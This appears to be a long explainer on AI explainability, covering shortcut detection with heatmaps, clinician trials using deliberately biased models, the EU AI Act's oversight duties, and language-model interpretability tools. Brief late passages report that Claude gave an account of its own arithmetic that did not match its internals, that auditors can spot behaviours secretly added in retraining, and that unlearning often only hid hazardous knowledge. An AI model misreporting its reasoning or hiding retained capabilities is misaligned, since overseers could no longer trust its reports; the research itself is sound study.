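Only the concept scores led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when participants had also been given a warning. These scores measure how much a model relies on a concept that somebody has named in advance, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The heatmaps did lower the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3, without lowering it for the sound one. Participants were judging a whole model, so these results don't show whether heatmaps help doctors with individual patients.

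*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism. It proposes a common measure for all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

Nobody suspected that the classifier relied on the copyright tag until researchers looked at the heatmaps. The tag was easier to find because it was common. If a fifth of the horse pictures have it, a person who opens ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. If only one picture in a hundred had it, the chance would be about 10%. SpRAy covers every picture in the class, so it doesn't depend on which ones a person happens to open, though a very rare tag might not form a group.

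Blur is a harder problem because it has no obvious position for a heatmap to highlight. Such shortcuts also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness. If one of these models can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains the shortcut that the model detects. The models found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public X-ray dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This test doesn't need a heatmap, but somebody must first think of testing for a particular difference, such as sharpness.

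### Removing a shortcut

The most direct remedy is to change the data, for example by cutting the tags out of the horse pictures and retraining the model. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital should supply X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, so that a model can't use the hospital as a clue.

Heatmaps can guide such corrections. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) applied relevance propagation to models that detect tumours in microscope images. The heatmaps exposed three problems: a bias in the labels, an artificial mark that the researchers had added to one class, and the effect of leaving a tissue type out of the training data. Reducing the label bias improved AUC by about 5%, though the researchers describe this only as a trend.

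Correcting the data is harder when a company downloads a model trained by somebody else. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images without labels for a particular task. Developers reuse these models for many purposes, so one shortcut can affect every use. The models convert each image into an embedding. The researchers extended relevance propagation to show which pairs of patches, one from each image, make two images' embeddings similar.

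One of the models, PubMedCLIP, rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they contained similar text. A classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the disease). But it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease whose X-rays came from the same mixed online collection as the COVID-19 cases.

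Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used model, also relied on text when it compared pictures of rubbish trucks. They removed the internal features that responded most to text. They also examined two systems that detect defects in manufactured products, one that simply compares pixels and another called PatchCore. Ordinary heatmaps showed that the first system was partly using the background, but not why. A second display, which divided the influence between coarse and fine detail, showed that the system depended on very fine detail. The researchers therefore blurred the images slightly before passing them to either system.

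| Model | Change in the images | Score before and after, original model | Score before and after, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classifying trucks | A logo on every picture | 85.0%, then 80.5% | 85.2%, then 85.0% |
| Simple defect detector | Smoother resizing | 0.92, then 0.80 | 0.94, then 0.93 |
| PatchCore | Smoother resizing | 0.92, then 0.85 | 0.97, then 0.96 |

The defect detectors are scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A perfect score is 1. Before the repair, the smoother resizing improved the images but raised the share of defects that the simple detector missed from 4% to 26%.

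Showing fine detail partly solves the problem of blur, because a shortcut that is hard to see in an ordinary heatmap may be obvious in another kind of chart. The repairs worked well, but the researchers tested them only on the changes they were designed to handle. Removing text features from CLIP could make it worse at tasks that require reading, such as recognising road signs.

Some shortcuts are harder to remove for the same reason. When several of these models compared pictures of fish, they relied on the people holding the fish. The accuracy of a fish classifier built on one of the models, Barlow Twins, fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on pictures that all contained people. Kauffmann and colleagues report no fix for this fault and note that features for recognising people are useful in many other tasks.

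## Clinicians reading an AI's heatmaps

The researchers who found the copyright tag were looking for faults, and they could edit a picture to test their suspicions. A doctor who sees the same kind of heatmap on a patient's X-ray has a diagnosis to make and usually can't run such a test. The heatmap protects the patient only if the doctor notices that it highlights the wrong part of the image and then gives the prediction less weight.

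The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To test whether clinicians can do this, researchers at the university gave them faulty models along with heatmaps that revealed the fault.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

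*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The trial was an online survey with nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning that their lungs could no longer do their job. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then made three assessments per patient, judging how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause. Accuracy was the share of assessments that were correct.

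The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for the diseases, and the last came with a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. In both groups, three of the six vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one.

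One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. One of the researchers told Axios, for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), that another model rated overweight people as having heart failure and that its heatmaps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

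| | No AI | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| With heatmaps | | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. A loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake in the nine assessments that a clinician made with these models. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of cases without a disease in which the clinician correctly rules it out, so the extra mistakes were mainly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient without it even though the heatmap highlighted the bones.

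If the clinicians had noticed the fault and ignored the model, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. That difference could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but they almost certainly did not restore all the lost accuracy. They also added 1.5 points with the standard model, which had no planted fault. If heatmaps exposed faults, they should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one.

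### Why an obvious fault went unnoticed

To reject a prediction because the heatmap highlights bones, a clinician must first know that the colours show what influenced the model, not where the disease is. The clinician must then work out that bone density is a sign of age and decide that age is a poor reason for this diagnosis. Old age does raise the risk of pneumonia, so the model's reasoning may not have seemed absurd.

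Many participants also had little reason to be suspicious. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. Training might therefore improve this result.

The trial took place on a website, the median participant was 34 years old, and no real patient depended on the answers. Clinicians might be more careful on a ward, but they would also be more rushed. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, an editorial published with the trial, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) warn that time pressure would probably worsen errors from automation bias, the usual medical term for overreliance. They add that deferring to a model can benefit patients where the model performs well, which makes the habit harder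 to break.

### What clinicians report and how they perform

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of these, 37 used heatmaps or similar displays of what influenced the model's output. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

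| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means that explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction. This outcome matters most for finding faults, but it has the fewest studies and the worst results.

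The row on diagnostic decisions is less favourable to explanations than it looks, because it includes studies that compare AI with explanations to no AI. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, for example, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects on diagnosis, but the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of those 6 points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. The heatmaps prompted some surgeons to change their decisions, but 31% of those changes were incorrect.

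Favourable ratings are weak evidence too. In a study of six types of explanation, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the displays. The data scientists in the census experiments also overestimated their understanding of shape functions.

Evidence from real hospital work is scarce. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues deployed a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but by the review's account the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is hard to interpret, since a correct prediction changes nothing when the doctor has already reached the same conclusion. In a study of narrowed neck arteries at three hospitals, doctors graded ultrasound videos more accurately when assisted by a model with explanations running in real time.

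About two thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

### When the prediction is wrong

Explanations can look good in a study that leaves out the cases where they could mislead. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result but acknowledges testing only correct advice, so anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

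The six safety studies in the review avoided this in various ways, such as by including cases the model had misclassified. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues found that ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, whichever type of explanation they saw. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. Adding maps of the tumour's location made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with the simplest display. In a third study, coloured heatmaps made no difference to the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

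The review's main count doesn't include two other relevant studies. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, didn't make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so a poor heatmap algorithm can't be the reason. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

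Heatmaps may still affect how sure people feel. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Each geneticist judged 18 photographs, first alone and then with a model that was wrong about six of them. Eighteen of the geneticists saw only the model's probabilities, while the other 13 also saw heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

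| Change after seeing the AI's output | Probabilities only | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100, when the AI was right | +19 | +15 |
| Correct answers per 100, when the AI was wrong | −21 | −21 |
| Confidence, when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The wrong predictions were equally harmful in both groups. But with heatmaps, the geneticists' confidence rose more when the model was right and fell more when it was wrong. In practice, a doctor who feels less sure might order another test or ask a colleague, but the experiment didn't allow either. The heatmap group had only 13 people, so a larger study is needed to test whether the difference in confidence holds.

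Radiographers and students also became wary without learning which predictions to reject. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 clinical examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants saw a heatmap for each X-ray and then the model's diagnosis. This feedback generally improved accuracy when the model was right, though not for students looking at abnormal X-rays, and it did not help when the model was wrong. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the session, apparently because they noticed that it was unreliable.

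### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but the doctor has to guess which feature there mattered. A concept-based display names the medical feature. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested such a display for telling melanomas from harmless moles. They trained their model partly on images in which dermatologists had marked and named the features they use for diagnosis. For a new image, the model gives a diagnosis, lists the features it has detected and shows where they are. A dermatologist can then check the marked spot for the named feature.

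Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions alone, then again with the explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant and is some of the best evidence that an explanation can add to the value of a prediction. But it is small, and if half the images were melanomas, it would amount to less than half an image per dermatologist. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

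A more serious weakness is that everyone saw the explanations on their second look at the images, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice. A comparison group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown how much.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Their gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or when the lesion was complex, which suggests they were working harder. This is consistent with the finding that physicians didn't study explanations of unsafe advice more closely, because doctors have a reason to check a prediction they already disagree with, but not bad advice they find plausible.

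Doctors have rated other concept-based displays well. In a study of ultrasound scans of unborn babies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of cases. Two studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between heatmaps and concept-based displays. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the highlighted areas were in the wrong place. In the other, seven radiologists used an interactive display of medical concepts, and both their understanding and their scoring of the scans improved. The studies had different designs, so the type of display may not be the only reason for the different results.

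Doctors may also dislike a display that exposes errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used three kinds of explanation for an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the explanation closest to their own clinical reasoning. Another let them verify individual lesions, which exposed local mistakes but not mistakes in how the AI combined its findings. The third was abstract and unpopular, and it lowered their confidence in the AI when it revealed errors in the overall decision. That loss of confidence was appropriate, but it would lower the display's score in a satisfaction survey.

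### Comparing one patient with others

The only two safety studies with positive results gave doctors something to compare. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues showed 16 doctors similar earlier cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most clearly. In a later study, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues gave ten doctors evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The doctors were more accurate than with an ordinary single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right.

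Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparison works because it makes doctors weigh alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and a heatmap highlights the lower part of one lung. A doctor would expect to see pneumonia there, so the heatmap looks convincing whether the prediction is right or wrong. Now suppose the screen instead shows earlier X-rays from two other patients, one with confirmed pneumonia and one with confirmed heart failure. To decide which is the better match, the doctor has to check the new X-ray for the features that distinguish the two diseases. The confirmed diagnoses are also evidence that does not depend on the model being right.

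This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The two studies shared a lead author and had 26 participants in total. The accuracy gains are consistent with more careful checking, but they don't show how the doctors reached their decisions.

In a careful randomised experiment, Mertes, Huber and colleagues found that counterfactuals in the form of redrawn medical images scored better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues call this the strongest evidence for comparison, and their review includes the experiment's 118 participants in its total of 861 clinicians. But the participants were not medical experts, so the results can't show whether a doctor would catch a model's mistake.

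Gallée and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they tested a model that justifies its predictions with medical attributes and typical examples. These explanations made six clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, both correct and incorrect. The review discusses this result alongside heatmaps, but the result counts just as much against displays based on concepts and examples.

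Similar cases chosen for comparison can also reflect a model's fault. If the age-biased model in the Michigan trial had chosen the comparison X-rays by its internal measure of similarity, it would probably have selected other elderly patients, including some with real pneumonia. PubMedCLIP made a comparable mistake when it rated X-rays as similar because they contained similar text. A safer tool would select cases by a separate method and always include some with a different diagnosis.

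### Showing doubt or withholding the prediction

Another option is to show how certain the model is. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw one surgical image with five possible additions to the outlines and rated each addition on a five-point scale.

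| Display | What it shows | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | How sure it is about each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the image resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map (a heatmap) | Which regions influenced the model most | 3.62 |

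A certainty map lets a surgeon see which part of an outline to double-check. The surgeons did not rank nearest neighbours (similar cases) significantly above outlines with no explanation, so showing them may not suit every task, especially during an operation.

The study measured only opinions. It used hand-drawn displays with made-up values, so the surgeons never saw a map that was wrong but showed high certainty. A biased model can show high certainty. For example, the model that associated old age with pneumonia might well have done so for every patient over 80.

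Software can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who worked without AI, with all of a model's predictions, or with some of the potentially harmful ones withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from overreliance, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

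### What Article 14 asks of the people in charge

The EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to catch faults of this kind. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the risk of overreliance.

These duties are not yet in force, because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most diagnostic software will fall under the later date, because medical devices with AI count as high-risk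 unless the manufacturer can certify them itself, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The Commission can still limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection, according to the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*.

Article 14 does not prescribe heatmaps or any other display. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* suggests that providers could help people understand the output through built-in features, instructions or training. If a manufacturer claims that its heatmap lets doctors interpret the output and detect anomalies, the Michigan trial is strong evidence against accepting that claim without a test. The trial's heatmaps showed the fault plainly, and the clinicians' diagnoses were still far worse than without AI. A good test would give the intended users a set of cases that includes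 known wrong predictions, then measure how many of those they reject with and without the display. It should also count how many correct predictions they reject, since a doctor who rejected every prediction would catch every error.

Knowing about overreliance is not enough to prevent it either. The radiographers trusted their AI less by the end of the session, and the geneticists felt less sure after wrong predictions, but wrong predictions still misled them.

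Clinicians who see one patient at a time are also very unlikely to notice some anomalies. Suppose a model flags pneumonia in 90 of 100 patients aged 80 or over, and only 40 of the 100 have it. There are at least 50 false alarms, but if 20 doctors share these patients, each sees only two or three, all in elderly people who could easily have had pneumonia. A bar chart of false alarms by age group would make the pattern obvious, provided the hospital records confirmed diagnoses and assigns someone to check the chart.

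## Why a language model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024, when people asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, it often answered 9.11. A heatmap over the question would highlight the two numbers, which the model has to use, but wouldn't show how the model interpreted them. In October 2024, the nonprofit lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that displays the model's internal activity.

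Monitor shows the model's reply to a prompt beside a list of internal units called neurons. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a neuron computes one number, its activation. Every neuron in the list has a short description of the text that activates it, and a second language model groups neurons with related descriptions. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups' topics included the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses.

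These subjects suggest how the mistake could arise. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A model that handles the numbers like dates or verses would put 9.11 after 9.8.

The user can test this by switching off a group, which sets its neurons' activations to zero, and asking again. Llama answered correctly with the distracting groups off. Transluce also found that switching off the Bible neurons made the model more accurate on other comparisons like this one.

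The most active neurons are not always the ones that matter, so Monitor can also rank them by their influence on a chosen part of the reply. Switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow. The usual shortcut is to multiply each neuron's activation by the slope of the output:

influence(i) ≈ a(i) × ∂y / ∂a(i)

Here a(i) is the activation of neuron i, and y could be the model's score for "9.11" minus its score for "9.8". Suppose y is 1.0, which gives "9.11" a 73% chance against "9.8". A neuron with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.2 has an influence of 0.6. If the influences of a group of neurons add up to 1.5, switching the group off should lower y to about −0.5 and the chance of the wrong answer to 38%. Like the relevance values in a heatmap, this is an estimate, so the user has to run the model again with the group switched off to check it.

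### How the neurons got their descriptions

The model has 458,752 of these neurons, far too many for people to describe. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce automated the work. Transluce ran a large collection of chats and web pages through the model and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed a description. It did this many times for each neuron, and a scoring program chose the best description.

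Another language model, called a simulator, scores the descriptions. It is given a description and some new passages, and has to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The table shows five candidate descriptions for one neuron.

| Proposed description | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
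| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The last description sounds sensible, since "stable" contains "stab", but the neuron responds to the letters and not to the idea.

A neuron's activation can also be negative, so each neuron needs two descriptions. One neuron has its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

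The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average over 100 random neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each attempt after seeing its score. The simulator had trained on automatic descriptions, which might have favored them over the expert's. With a simulator that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. They cost less than five cents a neuron, or about $21,000 in all. The expert took 3.6 minutes for each description, so describing every neuron in both directions by hand would take about 55,000 hours.

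Earlier attempts had gone much worse. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, according to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

A description can score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word stop" could still score well if the test passages contained few other uses of the word. Choi and colleagues add five random passages to the 20 strongest ones to penalise broad descriptions, but five passages won't contain many cases that fit a broad description without activating the unit.

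The descriptions also cover only the passages that activate a neuron most. A neuron can influence an answer when it is weakly active, and its description may not apply then. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Some of the neurons behind the 9.11 error might respond to any two numbers with a mark between them, and have a biblical description only because verses activate them most. Switching them off shows that they contribute to the error, but not that the model mistook 9.11 for a verse.

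At least one outside user has used Monitor on a similar problem. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, the user reports that Llama counted no r's in "berry". The user had been trying for some time to correct letter-counting errors with another method, and reports succeeding with Monitor's groups of neurons. This is one enthusiastic comment, and nobody has compared what people find with Monitor to what they find by trying different prompts.

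### Drawing the steps between question and answer

Monitor lists the units that matter but doesn't show how they affect one another. A date neuron might act directly on the answer or activate others that do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the attribution graph, a display of these connections developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each graph covers one prompt and one token of the reply.

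They started by replacing the neurons with something they expected to be easier to read. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model needs more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers from features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a recognisable concept. Training minimises a total of this form:

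loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is a layer's real output, ŷ is the reproduction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but usually less accurate. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at any token.

The substitute is far from perfect. In a small 18-layer model, replacing all the neurons with features changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original model got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

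For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer equal to the difference between the reproduction and the real output. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as it was on that prompt. The patched model gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute it differently.

With everything else frozen, the influences on each feature simply add up. The line from feature s to feature t has the weight

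A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature for "6 plus 9" receives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from a feature for numbers ending in 6, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one for numbers ending in 9, and −0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 2.0, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. A pruning program keeps the features and lines that most influence the answer. It typically removes nine tenths of the features while losing a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of lines usually remain.

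The researchers then grouped similar features by hand. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and the researchers combined the three features into one box. Automatic grouping did not produce all the boxes they needed.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model. They reverse the sign of every activation in one box and check whether the later boxes and the answer change as the lines predict. The results agree with the graphs, with some exceptions.

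### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three main paths. One deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the total at different levels of precision and put it around 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

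The features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, look like an unnecessary step, but the model can't do without something of the kind. Suppose a single feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly. Its input would be one amount for the first number, g(x), plus another for the second, h(y), measured from its threshold. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. To recognise a sum, the network first has to recognise particular combinations and then group those that make that sum.

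The interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate.

| Features suppressed | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |

In both altered cases, the answer stayed about the right size but its last digit changed. One possible explanation fits only the 98: without the 6, the model might be adding 9 to itself, and 18 ends in 8. In the other case, the same reasoning gives 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such coincidences.

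The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph contains no such step. Claude may not be lying, because it could have learned from textbooks how to explain addition but learned to do it in some other way. In this example, Claude answered at once. When a model writes out its working before answering, the later steps can depend on the earlier ones.

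A display of the model's internals exposed an anomaly that people would have missed by reading only its words, so asking Llama why it chose 9.11 would be a poor substitute for inspecting those internals.

### What the graphs leave out

The addition graph is one of the successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the researchers got a satisfying account from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words can take a person several hours to analyse, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers.

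The error terms are one reason for the failures. They guarantee that the patched model gives the right output, but they have no description and no incoming lines. If most of the influence on an answer passes through them, the reader can trace the answer back only to unexplained numbers.

Because the method freezes attention, the graph also shows only what information moved between tokens, not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no effect on the answer, and the researchers suspect it worked mainly by directing attention. The interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal this influence either.

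The hand-made groups depend on the analyst's judgement. For a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because it was active on his name in this prompt. Another analyst might have left it out or labelled the group differently. A finished diagram with a dozen labelled boxes looks much more certain than the hundreds of features behind it. The intervention tests offer some protection, because a badly chosen group should fail to have the predicted effect, but they can't rule out another grouping that would pass just as well.

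Confidence in features also fell more widely during 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God. For practical uses such as lie detection, features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

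### Tools that outsiders can use

Outsiders can't inspect Claude because Anthropic's models are closed, but they can apply the same method to models whose weights are public. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, computes attribution graphs for these models, shows them in the interface that the Anthropic researchers used, and lets users change features to test a graph.

Neuronpedia is a public website that requires no programming. A visitor can enter a prompt, get an attribution graph, look up the features in it and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. The site covers models from companies including Google, Meta and Alibaba. It generates many of its feature descriptions automatically. One of its methods, *np_max-act-logits*, is modelled on Anthropic's and gives a language model short passages around the strongest activations, along with the ten tokens that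 the feature most promotes. Because these descriptions depend on the strongest activations, they have the same weakness as Monitor's.

Open tools allow independent tests. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied the method to a mechanism that was already understood. Such tests are useful because an analyst who doesn't know how a model works can't tell a correct graph from a merely plausible one.

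### A return to neurons

Transluce had used neurons partly because they were cheap, as they avoid the cost of training a second network to find features. In late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are also easier to understand than the field had assumed. Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, and estimated that about 90% of neuron directions have one main job, often with small related uses. (Positive and negative activations count separately, as in Transluce's descriptions.)

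Some commentators called this a historic result. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers it important but overstated, and cautions that the 90% can't be compared directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result holds for models with unpublished designs.

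The finding would make Monitor's lists more trustworthy, but not completely so, because Goodfire acknowledges that models also make some use of low activations outside a neuron's main function. A Bible neuron that is weakly active on 9.11 could be an example.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

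Neurons were more helpful where nobody had such examples. An auditor could compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find behaviours that the retraining had secretly added. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested for removing this knowledge appeared only to hide it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss.

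### Translating activity into text

Someone reading a list of neurons or a graph of features still has to work out what the parts mean together. Newer tools attempt that step too. In December 2025 Anthropic published *Activation Oracles*, language models that answer questions about their own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what activations contain without needing a question.

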